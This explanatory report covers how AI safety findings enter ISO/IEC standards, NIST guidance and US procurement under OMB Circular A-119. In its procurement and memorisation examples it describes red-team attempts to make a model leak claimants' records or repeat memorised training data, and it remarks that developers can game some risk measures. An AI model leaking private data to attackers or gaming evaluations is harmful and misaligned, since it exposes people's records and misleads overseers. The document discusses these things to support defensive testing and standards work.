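# How AI safety research becomes voluntary consensus standards

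## What a consensus standard is and how one is made

A voluntary consensus standard is a document that a private body agrees on through procedures that are open, balanced and subject to appeal. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. The A4 paper size is a familiar example. If a laboratory discovers that a certain kind of prompt makes a language model ignore its safety training, the discovery binds nobody until someone writes it into a text that other organisations adopt, and a standard is one kind of text that can include it. The main producers of AI standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work through a joint committee, and IEEE, a professional association of engineers.

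ISO and IEC's Guide 2 defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for some activity or its results, for common and repeated use. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the core of this definition. Consensus here means general agreement, which need not be unanimous, with no important party still firmly opposed on a matter of substance.

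NIST distinguishes consensus standards from the guidelines it also publishes regularly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a recent draft guideline on how to measure the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 and will then settle the text itself. The final version will not be a consensus standard, because no committee of outside members votes on it. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any research group can publish one, and a standard may or may not call for its use.

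A regulation comes from a public authority, and people must obey it. Legislators often cite a standard in a rule instead of spelling out the technical detail. In Circular A-119, the White House budget office also instructs US agencies to prefer consensus standards to ones they write themselves.

### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are countries, each represented by a national body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States. On any one committee, a national body can be a participating member, which must vote, or an observing member, which mostly follows the work.

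Until the autumn of 2026, the joint AI committee worked under a special supplement of rules for information technology, of which ISO/IEC (2024) is one edition. In a circular of 1 May, ISO (2026) announced a single set of rules for all committees, which took effect on 5 October. The sequence of stages has not changed.

A project can begin as a preliminary work item, essentially a topic that somebody is exploring. If nobody turns it into a formal proposal within 24 months, it drops off the programme. A formal proposal goes to a ballot of the committee's members. This normally lasts 12 weeks, though the chair can cut it to eight, according to clauses of the new rules quoted by JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's national body and its standards association. Members that support the project are also expected to supply experts.

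Those experts write the working draft together in a working group. National bodies nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity. A researcher with a new result can contribute most easily at this stage, because a persuasive comment is enough to change a working draft, while later changes have to pass a ballot. From October 2026 ISO requires every project to belong to a working group, and it will cancel existing projects that still lack one after April 2027.

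The working group passes its text to the whole committee as a committee draft. National bodies send comments, the experts answer them, and a difficult text can go through more than one round. When the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft International Standard and the enquiry ballot begins, in which all national bodies can vote, including those of countries with no seat on the committee.

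An older ISO planning sheet sets two conditions for approval at this point. At least two thirds of the committee's participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. ISO's monthly bulletin for August 2026 gives a shorter version, approval by 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). If 30 participating members and 15 other countries vote for or against a draft, it needs at least 20 yes votes from the 30 and fails if any 12 of the 45 vote no. Just over a quarter of the voting countries can therefore block a draft that most of them want.

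If the enquiry vote is unanimous, the committee can send the text straight to publication. Otherwise, the experts deal with the comments and produce a final draft, on which the national bodies vote for six weeks under the same thresholds. This last ballot is a yes-or-no vote, and technical changes can no longer be made. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

Until October 2026 every project also ran on a track of 18, 24 or 36 months, which began when the proposal passed, according to ISO's planner for committees. Most of the proposals in ISO's list of new projects for August 2026 were on the 36-month track (ISO, 2026). One of the registered projects, a report on applying existing AI standards to drones, entered the programme on 11 August 2026 with a limit date of 11 August 2029 and a cancellation date one day later.

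ISO has now abolished the tracks. Every project must reach the final approval stage within 36 months, and ISO's central office cancels those that do not. It also cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry ballot six months before the deadline. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO describes this regime as stricter, which is true for slow projects. It helps less if someone wants a quick standard on frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models), because a committee may finish early but no official track now limits it to 18 months.

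The 36 months also exclude the stages before drafting and after enquiry. In total, the rules allow a project up to about six and a half years: 24 months as a preliminary item, 12 weeks for the proposal ballot, 48 months for drafting and enquiry, and 18 weeks to prepare and vote on the final draft.

A committee remains responsible for a standard after publishing it. From May 2027, each standard will carry a stability date, the year until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. Before that date, someone must review the text, consider whether it is outdated, and recommend that the committee confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. Test methods for AI safety can lose their value within a year, so the choice of date may matter as much as how quickly the first edition is published.

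### Lighter documents and shortcuts

A committee that is not ready to publish a full standard can publish a technical specification or a technical report instead. A technical specification can contain requirements, as a standard does, but it covers a subject where the technique is still developing or members cannot yet agree on a standard. A technical report contains information and no requirements. For example, the AI committee's report TR 24028, published in 2020, covers the trustworthiness of AI systems. Neither document has to go through the worldwide enquiry ballot, because the committee's participating members approve it, traditionally by a two-thirds majority for a specification and a simple majority for a report. Neither can get the 12-month extension.

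Safety research fits most easily into a technical report, but technical reports have the least force. A survey of the literature contains nothing to conform to, whereas a company can claim to conform to a standard and a customer can write that standard into a contract.

A standard can also be written elsewhere and submitted as a finished text. Under the old fast-track procedure, a national body or recognised partner organisation submitted an existing standard directly to the enquiry ballot, skipping the working and committee drafts. Microsoft's Office file format became ISO/IEC 29500 this way in 2008, after the industry body Ecma International submitted it. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, had another shortcut, called PAS transposition, for specifications from consortia it had approved in advance. A single "Adoption Process" replaced both routes in October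 2026. Such shortcuts suit AI better than most fields because AI companies and consortia tend to have a working specification long before a committee starts drafting one.

### SC 42, the committee for AI

ISO and IEC created SC 42, their subcommittee for artificial intelligence, in 2017 as part of JTC 1. ANSI, an American organisation, provides the secretariat, which runs the subcommittee's calendar and paperwork. ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. SC 42 leads JTC 1's programme on AI and advises the many other ISO and IEC committees that are writing AI into the standards of their own industries. In August 2026 these included committees with proposals on AI for tourism data and for space systems.

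Five working groups draft the standards: foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. Joint groups with other committees cover software testing, natural language processing and conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard.

Several ISO groups work on AI safety. Judging by the projects NIST contributes to, the trustworthiness group handles the texts on risks in generative AI and on reliability. The joint group for software testing has a series on testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. The foundational group is responsible for a common data format for AI incident reports, with an editor from NIST. The security of AI systems falls under SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, rather than SC 42.

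The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted six published standards and 22 in preparation, with 31 participating and 16 observing members. Today ISO credits SC 42 with 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' development goals. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the second includes only documents that ISO has matched to a goal, but they suggest a roughly tenfold increase. Many more are in progress, and in March 2026 NIST alone was contributing to 14 SC 42 projects or series. The number of outside organisations with full liaison status, which lets them see documents and comment but not vote, rose from eight to 26. The new ones include MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

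An individual researcher cannot join SC 42. Each country has a mirror committee, a national group that follows the international committee's work and prepares the country's votes and comments. The American one belongs to INCITS, an ANSI-accredited standards organisation for information technology. A researcher normally joins through an employer that is a member, and can then comment on drafts, argue over the US position, and ask to be put forward as an expert for an international working group. ANSI then casts a single vote for the United States, which counts as much as any other country's. The formal route is the same for a frontier laboratory and a university department, though membership and influence on these committees are uneven.

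### NIST and CAISI

In many countries the government directs standards work, but in the United States a government agency is one participant among many. NIST, which does measurement research and has no regulatory powers, describes its role as carrying out pre-standardization research (the measuring and drafting that comes before a formal proposal), sending experts to the committees, and helping organisations use the results. This help includes "crosswalks", tables that match the parts of its AI Risk Management Framework to the clauses of other frameworks and standards. NIST also coordinates the positions of the federal agencies that take part in AI standards work.

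The research role matters most for safety findings, because that is where someone decides whether a subject is ready for a standard. NIST sorts topics by how urgently the world needs a standard and how mature the science is. Terminology, test methods and metrics, security, privacy, and transparency between companies in the supply chain are urgent and ready. Energy use, conformity assessment and datasets for testing need more scientific work first. Interpretability and explainability, which concern why a model produced a given output, need "significant foundational work". By that ranking, some of the most active areas of safety research are the furthest from a standard. NIST also notes that AI standards tend to trail the technology, whereas in other fields a technology often needs a standard to function.

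NIST's AI work is split between its Information Technology Laboratory, which does most of the standards work, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, often to examine a model before its release, and evaluates risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It writes guidelines based on what it learns. CAISI's direct role in standards is smaller than one might expect from its name. It is supposed to work with other NIST staff to help industry develop them.

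CAISI's name has changed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it and made it industry's main point of contact for testing, as SSTI, a US non-profit for science and technology policy, reported. Its current name is the title of its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks on that page are largely those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, which is an awkward aim in a committee where every country has one vote.

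The second renaming followed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order uses the term much more broadly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order adopts US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, so a modest program that makes recommendations counts as SI. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*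 (Stanciuc, 2026).

The day after the signing, NIST edited its main AI page, which is now titled "Super intelligence". The change has been inconsistent elsewhere. Giella found both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

The order does not bind ISO or IEC. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, still uses the term "artificial intelligence", and its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, still defines an "AI system". American experts who want to bring a NIST text on "SI" into a working group will have to change the term back to "AI".

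## OMB Circular A-119: why US agencies rely on private standards

US federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. The requirement comes from section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and from Circular A-119, a standing instruction from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies to both regulation and purchasing. If a consensus standard includes a method for testing AI models, an agency that wants such a test has to consider that method before designing its own.

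### The Act, the Circular and their revisions

Circular A-119 already told agencies to prefer consensus standards before the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 made that preference law and added a duty to report exceptions. Section 12(d) of the Act also requires agencies to consult standards bodies, and to participate in their work when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. In 2001 Congress exempted this participation from a law that stops agencies from paying membership and conference fees.

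OMB revised the Circular in 1998, mostly to bring it into line with the Act. OMB used the revision to adopt the Act's terminology, tell agencies how to report, and direct the Secretary of Commerce to issue guidance on conformity assessment, according to the Department of Energy's summary, *OMB Circular A-119*.

The January 2016 revision was more substantial. OMB (2016) listed the factors agencies should weigh when choosing a standard and asked them to review the standards cited in their regulations every three to five years. It also explained what trade law requires and told agencies to consider whether the people affected by a rule can obtain the standard it cites. Agencies could still use private standards made outside the consensus process in some cases, as commenters had wanted for emerging technologies.

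The Circular governs the internal management of the executive branch and creates no rights enforceable in court. If an agency ignores a developer's preferred standard, the developer can't sue on the basis of the Circular alone.

OMB said it would review the Circular within five years, by January 2021, but the 2016 text was still in use in mid-2026. NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*, last updated in September 2025, mentions no later revision. *Subpart 11.1* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, still cites the Circular and repeats its preference. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was still reporting under the Circular in May 2026, as Stevens (2026) shows in *FY 2025 NTTAA DHS Annual Agency Report on Standards Activities*.

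The purchasing rules are changing. *FAR Overhaul*, the replacement text for this part of the rulebook, keeps the preference word for word but drops the instruction to include a standard notice inviting bidders to suggest alternatives to a government-unique standard (one that an agency writes for its own use). The Circular still requires agencies to give many bidders that opportunity, but contracting officers may be more likely to overlook the requirement once the notice is gone from their rulebook. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with proposals that OMB (2026) described as the first of three releases. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) does not list this part, so a proposal on it may still come.

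Current AI policy favors private standards even more strongly. In March 2026 the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, but to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). NIST's *United States Standards Strategy Released* reports that ANSI's national strategy, published in January 2026, also reaffirms private-sector leadership.

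### The tests for a consensus body

OMB counts an organisation as a voluntary consensus standards body if its process has five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's objections, and resolves conflicts impartially.
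- Appeals: participants can take complaints about procedure to an impartial appeals process.
- Consensus: participants reach general agreement, and the body considers objections fairly.

An earlier draft of the 2016 revision defined openness more strictly, requiring opportunities to participate "at all stages", but OMB dropped those words after commenters objected to the burden. A standard that includes patented technology qualifies only if the standards body has a clear licensing policy, which normally means reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The body can be based in any country.

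Agencies can still use a standard from a body that fails these tests. Suppose a group of AI companies publishes a security benchmark but lets only its founders vote on changes. The group would probably fail on openness and balance. An agency may use the benchmark if no suitable consensus standard exists or the existing one is impractical. It may also accept the benchmark as an alternative way to meet a requirement based on a consensus standard. In either case, it should consider how closely the group's process matches the five attributes.

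In practice, this creates an order of preference: consensus standards, then other private standards that the market already uses widely, then government-unique standards.

NIST's guidelines don't fit clearly into this order. OMB defines a government-unique standard as one that the government develops for its own use and that the private sector generally doesn't use unless it has to. If developers chose to adopt a NIST guideline on testing models, the guideline would not obviously meet that definition, but it would not be a consensus standard either.

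### When an agency may write its own standard

Agencies need not use a consensus standard that is "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical," and "impractical" is defined broadly. It covers any standard that the agency itself judges would fail to serve its needs, would be infeasible, inadequate or inefficient, or would be more burdensome or less useful than another standard.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, has used the exception several times. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) includes its explanations. In 2000 the commission wrote its own rules for bunk beds because the industry standard did too little to stop children from becoming trapped. In 2003 it rejected a private standard on lead in candle wicks because it considered the standard technically unsound and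 doubted that manufacturers would follow it. More recently, when it needed warning labels for packs of button batteries, it assessed 14 American, Australian and international standards and found that none met the law's requirements by itself. It drew on several of them to write the labelling rule, but adopted a private standard for the products that contain the batteries.

Congress sometimes decides which type of standard an agency will use. Stevens reports that a 2006 port security law directs DHS to produce government-unique standards for radiation detectors. DHS also sponsors consensus standards for the same kind of equipment.

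An agency must tell NIST by 31 December each year where it chose a government-unique standard over a consensus standard in the previous fiscal year, and explain why. NIST publishes the explanations and passes them to OMB. If the standard is in a regulation, the agency must also give its reasons in the preamble. The Circular doesn't require OMB to approve the decision. The extra work and having to justify the choice publicly may discourage a small office but are unlikely to stop a determined regulator.

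### Government staff on the committees

Agencies can also shape a standard before they have to decide whether to use it. DHS is on the INCITS committee that mirrors SC 42 in the United States, and it co-leads a federal working group on AI standards with NIST. DHS staff also co-edited ISO/IEC 19795-10, a method for measuring how much biometric systems' performance varies between demographic groups. Stevens reports that the project took four years and that all 26 participating members of the responsible ISO/IEC subcommittee approved the standard before it came out in October 2024.

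Under the Circular, staff who take part in standards work on behalf of an agency at government expense need the agency's authorisation. They are supposed to act as equal members, so they can debate, vote and chair committees. They can also sit on a standards organisation's board if the board is involved in setting standards. However, they should avoid undue influence and the appearance of it. Their participation does not commit the agency to endorse the resulting standard, and an agency may use a standard that none of its staff worked on.

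Staff should also avoid contradicting their agency's established positions, and when several agencies attend, their staff should present a single position if they can. This can conflict with the role of experts in ISO's working groups, who formally serve in a personal capacity. A NIST researcher who thinks a draft safety test is too weak may not be free to say so if NIST has already taken a different position.

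### Example: a red-team test before buying a model

Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a language model to help staff search claimants' files. Before signing the contract, the agency wants a red team to try to make the model reveal one claimant's records to another.

The agency can first ask what the vendor has already done. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to add terms on unbiased output to their purchasing policies for language models. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) notes that an agency may also ask about a vendor's red-teaming, depending on the planned use. But OMB's memorandum expires after two years unless extended, and a vendor's description of its own red-teaming may not show how the model would behave with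 claimants' files.

If a consensus standard for red-teaming exists, the agency should consider it first. The Circular lists questions to ask about the standard, including how much protection it offers, how clear it is, what it costs to follow, and how the technology has changed since its last revision. If the agency is satisfied with the answers, it can cite all or part of the standard in its call for bids. The standard might specify how testers choose attacks and record results, but the agency still decides what it needs from the model, such as no successful leaks in 1,000 attempts. OMB prefers requirements of this kind, which state a result and let the vendor decide how to achieve it.

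If an agency prefers its own test to an adequate consensus standard, the Circular's contract-by-contract procedure requires it to identify the test as government-unique, let bidders propose alternatives, and explain any refusal in its annual report. These steps do not apply when an agency buys commercial off-the-shelf products. A subscription to a standard chatbot might well be exempt, while a model adapted to the agency's files might not. The exemption could become more important, since the White House list of OMB memoranda for 2026 includes one from April on increasing purchases of commercial products and services.

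If no consensus standard exists, the agency can use a private benchmark, write its own test, ask standards bodies whether they would like to develop one, or run an open and balanced drafting process itself. If a committee is likely to finish a practical standard in time, the agency should join the committee, or at least follow its work, instead of writing its own. A draft two years from publication is of little help to an office that has to choose a vendor this quarter, so the two red-teaming parts of SC 42's testing series would meet this condition only if they were published in time for the agency to use them.

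An outdated standard is harder to deal with, and it is probably the most likely problem for AI. For example, a standard might list attacks that worked on models three years ago, and a new model might block them all but fail against a more recent technique. The agency could keep the standard's sampling and reporting procedures and add newer attacks. It could also use a more current private benchmark, or declare the standard impractical and write a replacement, which requires an explanation. The agency can do any of these without waiting for the committee to revise the standard, although its staff can press for a revision.

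If the agency had written the old standard into a regulation, it would generally have to go through rulemaking to change the reference, and the normal review comes only every three to five years. OMB calls for an earlier review when someone gives the agency adequate evidence of an urgent safety problem or a change in the technology, and affected companies can petition for one. Agencies can therefore update requirements for a fast-moving subject such as red-teaming more easily in purchase contracts than in regulations.

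### How many exceptions agencies report

In fiscal year 2024, the 23 agencies that reported to NIST were using 83 government-unique standards in place of consensus standards, according to Reczek. No agency withdrew a government-unique standard that year. Two of the 83 were new, the battery labels and a set of standard test conditions from the Federal Trade Commission, and neither concerns AI. The government-wide summary does not sort the other 81 by subject.

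The total number of reported exceptions is a poor guide to how many AI tests agencies write for themselves. It leaves out the Department of Defense and NASA, which report by category through a separate system. NIST also tells agencies they need not report a government-unique standard where no similar consensus standard exists. Consensus standards for testing frontier models are scarce, so an agency could write several such tests without adding to the count. The number of reported exceptions might rise as committees publish more AI standards, because agencies would then have to explain tests they were already using.

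### Expertise, cost and trade against public control

OMB first defends the policy on grounds of expertise and cost. Agencies save the cost of writing standards, and suppliers can sell the government the same products they sell to everyone else. The Circular doesn't estimate the savings, but the agency reports show how much the government relies on outside work. The Access Board, a small agency that sets accessibility rules, cites about 25 consensus standards in its guidelines, and product safety commission staff worked on voluntary standards for 88 products or hazards in a single year (Reczek includes both reports). Either agency would find it difficult to replace all of these standards with its own.

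Trade agreements provide another reason. Under World Trade Organization rules, the United States must base technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A separate agreement sets a similar rule for government purchasing. Both let a country depart from a weak standard. But if the US government wrote its own AI test when a suitable international one was available, foreign suppliers could object that the test was an unnecessary barrier to trade.

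The main objection to the policy is that it lets industry make decisions about public safety. OMB answers that agencies keep their legal authority to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much protection to require. A regulator used that authority in the bunk bed case. The Circular also suggests that agencies can give less scrutiny to standards that mainly describe measurements than to those based on less objective judgments. A committee could then define how to count successful attacks on a model, and a public authority could set the acceptable limit.

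This division is less clear for AI than for bunk beds. Whoever designs a red-team test must also choose which harms to look for, how skilled the attackers should be and how long they get. Through these choices, a committee can make a product look safe without setting a pass mark. The product safety commission could examine a bed and see where a child might get stuck. An agency buying a frontier model depends much more on the developer for access and technical knowledge, so it may not be able to show that an industry-backed test is inadequate.

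The reporting rule adds to this problem because an agency must send NIST an explanation if it replaces a weak consensus standard, but not if it accepts one. Balance on the committee is supposed to prevent weak standards, but OMB acknowledges that fees and the available ways of participating can keep small companies and public interest groups away. People outside the committee may also have to pay to read a standard that has become part of a regulation. Before the 2016 revision, some commenters wanted all such standards to be free online. OMB left the legal question to the Office of the Federal Register and asked agencies to work with publishers on access.

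The objection is serious, but it is also a reason for safety researchers to take part. Regulators in a hurry are likely to look first at what standards committees have already published. A demanding test in that text can become a legal requirement, but if the text contains only general advice, the regulator has to accept it or find the expertise to write something better.

For some of the most serious risks, the government is acting without waiting for a standards committee. A June 2026 executive order calls for a government benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and decide which count as "covered frontier models". Agencies are to develop the process in consultation with NIST, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such models before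 a wider release, and the order authorises no mandatory licensing.

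## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

NIST publishes most of its AI guidance without going through a standards body. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology, sector or use. None of these documents is a consensus standard, but standards committees, companies and at least one state legislature have relied on them.

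### NIST's publication series

NIST sorts its documents into numbered series. Many of its guidelines are Special Publications (SP), including the SP 800 series on computer security. NIST usually invites public comment on draft revisions. On 22 October 2026, for example, its bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft revision of SP 800-221, which covers managing technology risks across a whole enterprise, and invited comments until 7 December.

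NIST's internal reports (IRs) often record research or the results of a meeting. IR 8621 covers a workshop on 14 May 2026 at which more than 400 participants discussed how to handle AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating SP 800-61, the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. This internal report is therefore a step towards a guideline. However, NIST has also given an IR number to a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, so the label doesn't reliably indicate what a document contains.

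NIST put its main AI documents in a separate series, NIST AI. The framework is AI 100-1 and the profile for generative AI is AI 600-1. A newer series, SP 2400, seems to be replacing it. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems was AI 100-2 in earlier editions, but the November 2026 draft is SP 2400-102.

NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the process behind the framework as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". Anyone could comment, so the process would probably do well on OMB's test of openness. But as with NIST's other guidelines, the commenters had no vote. The last formal step for the generative AI profile came one day before publication, when NIST's own Editorial Review Board approved it. The zero drafts, which NIST writes for standards bodies to take over, are a separate project.

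### From an act of Congress to version 1.0

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. NIST published a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, and full drafts in March and August 2022. It also held three workshops and many smaller meetings. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, just over two years after the Act became law. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes the project as taking 18 months, which matches the time since the request for information.

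Even that pace was too slow to keep up with AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the framework's second draft and its final version, and version 1.0 does not treat generative AI separately.

NIST meant the framework to suit any sector and any use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) commits NIST to regular reviews, including one with formal input from the AI community by 2028. Major revisions change the first number of the version, and minor revisions change the second. The companion Playbook contains more practical suggestions. NIST accepts comments on it at any time and reviews them twice a year.

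### The four functions and the marks of trustworthy AI

Risk, in the framework, combines how likely an event is with how serious its consequences would be. NIST divides the work of managing it into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will accept. This function runs through the other three.
- Map: it works out where and how people will use the system, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
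- Measure: it tests the system and tracks the risks it has found.
- Manage: it decides which risks to deal with first, and how.

The benefits agency that wanted a model to search claimants' files could apply all four of the framework's functions. It would name someone with the authority to withdraw the model (govern), list the people whose records it might expose (map), run the red-team test (measure), and then fix, restrict or drop the model (manage).

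Each function has categories and subcategories, which NIST words as outcomes. The outcome in Measure 2.10, for example, is that the organisation has examined and documented the system's privacy risk. The outcome in Manage 2.4 is that the organisation has a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that the people responsible for doing so know it is their job.

The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning it does its intended job consistently. It should also be safe, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy, and treat people fairly, with harmful bias managed. People should be able to understand how it works and why it gives a particular output, and someone should be accountable for it and transparent about it. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the rest, and accountability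 and transparency as related to all the others.

The framework sets no limits on how much risk an AI system may pose. NIST deliberately leaves risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear, to each organisation and any applicable laws or industry rules. Two companies can therefore follow the framework, find the same flaw and make opposite decisions about release. NIST also acknowledged in 2023 that experts did not agree on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and that developers can game some measures. These problems would have made it hard to set limits.

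### The Generative AI Profile

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. NIST released the companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, on 26 July 2024. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

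| Risk | Main concern |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, and advice on crime or self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal or other sensitive data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources |
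| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, undue distrust or emotional entanglement |
| Information integrity | Misleading content on a large scale |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
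| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse images and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models or software that nobody has checked properly |

The rest of the profile is mostly tables of suggested actions, more than 200 according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Each action has a number that ties it to a subcategory of the framework, so MS-2.10-001 is the first action under Measure 2.10. Each action also has tags that link it to one or more of the 12 risks.

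The actions vary greatly in how demanding they are. A company can satisfy some of them by writing a policy, while others apply directly to frontier AI. NIST suggests that before developers build a highly capable model, they plan how to test whether it could help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. In a few places it names specific tools, including benchmarks for bias and NIST's own testing platform, Dioptra.

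Coverage is uneven, partly because NIST gathered material through a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (recording where a piece of content came from). Provenance appears repeatedly in the tables, while many of the framework's subcategories have no suggested actions.

NIST also limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. This makes the text easier to defend, but it also becomes outdated sooner because the field is moving quickly. On biological weapons, for instance, NIST relied on studies that had found language models only minimally more helpful than a search engine for planning an attack, and it limited that finding to the models of the time. The July 2024 text still seems to be the current edition, although CAISI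 has since addressed how to measure such help in its draft guideline on uplift.

### Example: memorised training data

One of the profile's privacy risks illustrates how a research result can become a numbered action. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the right prompt can make them repeat those parts word for word. If the text included somebody's address or medical details, a stranger might be able to extract them.

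Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how much memorisation occurs and under what conditions. They found that models emit more memorised text as model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and prompt length increase. Each relationship is log-linear, so every tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of memorisation. The pattern was more complicated across different families of models. They expected the problem to get worse as models grew, unless developers took steps against it.

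A tester could learn from these results to use long prompts, to look especially at passages that occur many times in the training data, and to repeat the test whenever the model gets bigger.

NIST links to the paper in the profile's section on data privacy, which notes that language models under attack have revealed sensitive information from their training data, and that the risk may extend to data found in only a few training samples. The section doesn't mention any of the three relationships.

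Several of the suggested actions relate to the problem, including two under the privacy subcategory, Measure 2.10. In MS-2.10-001, NIST recommends red-teaming to check for a long list of failures, including the output of training data. It doesn't specify a prompt length, sample size or acceptable rate of leakage. A company could record the action as done after feeding its model long extracts from thousands of training documents, or after having an employee ask a chatbot for private information for an afternoon. The second test would probably find much less leakage.

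The other action under Measure 2.10, MS-2.10-003, is to verify that the developer has removed duplicates from the training data, "particularly regarding synthetic data". This would help reduce memorisation, since a model is more likely to reproduce repeated passages. But NIST tagged the action as relevant to bias and homogenisation, which suggests it had a different problem in mind.

A third action, MG-3.1-004, comes under Manage 3.1, which covers third-party resources. It calls for reasonable measures to prevent or flag outputs that reproduce particular training data, but NIST doesn't explain how to find them.

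NIST gave none of these three actions the Data Privacy tag. The red-teaming action has tags for human-AI configuration, information integrity and intellectual property. A privacy officer who searches the tables for the Data Privacy tag will find advice on scanning a model's output for personal data, but will miss the test for memorised text and the removal of duplicates.

Some of the vagueness is reasonable. Carlini and colleagues studied particular models, and their numbers might not have suited later ones. Developers also use the profile for images, audio and video, not only text. But NIST could have set no limit and still asked testers to report their prompt lengths and check heavily duplicated passages. It came closer to this with model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when developers train a model on too much AI-generated content. MS-2.11-005 suggests assessing the proportion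 of synthetic data in the training set.

The loss of detail matters for standards because a committee that starts from the profile would know to test for memorised data, but would have to go back to the research to write a test that two laboratories could carry out in the same way.

### How NIST's text reaches formal standards

The AI RMF's most direct route into standards is citation. NIST reported in March 2026 that published standards explicitly refer to the framework. Such a reference can be weak, however, since it may only direct readers to background material.

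NIST's crosswalks are tables that match the framework to other texts. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard for AI, can use a crosswalk to see which parts of the AI RMF its existing work covers. The tables match texts by subject but show little about how demanding each one is. For example, two documents may both address privacy testing when only one requires a test. Outside researchers do similar work, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* combines the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act in a single taxonomy.

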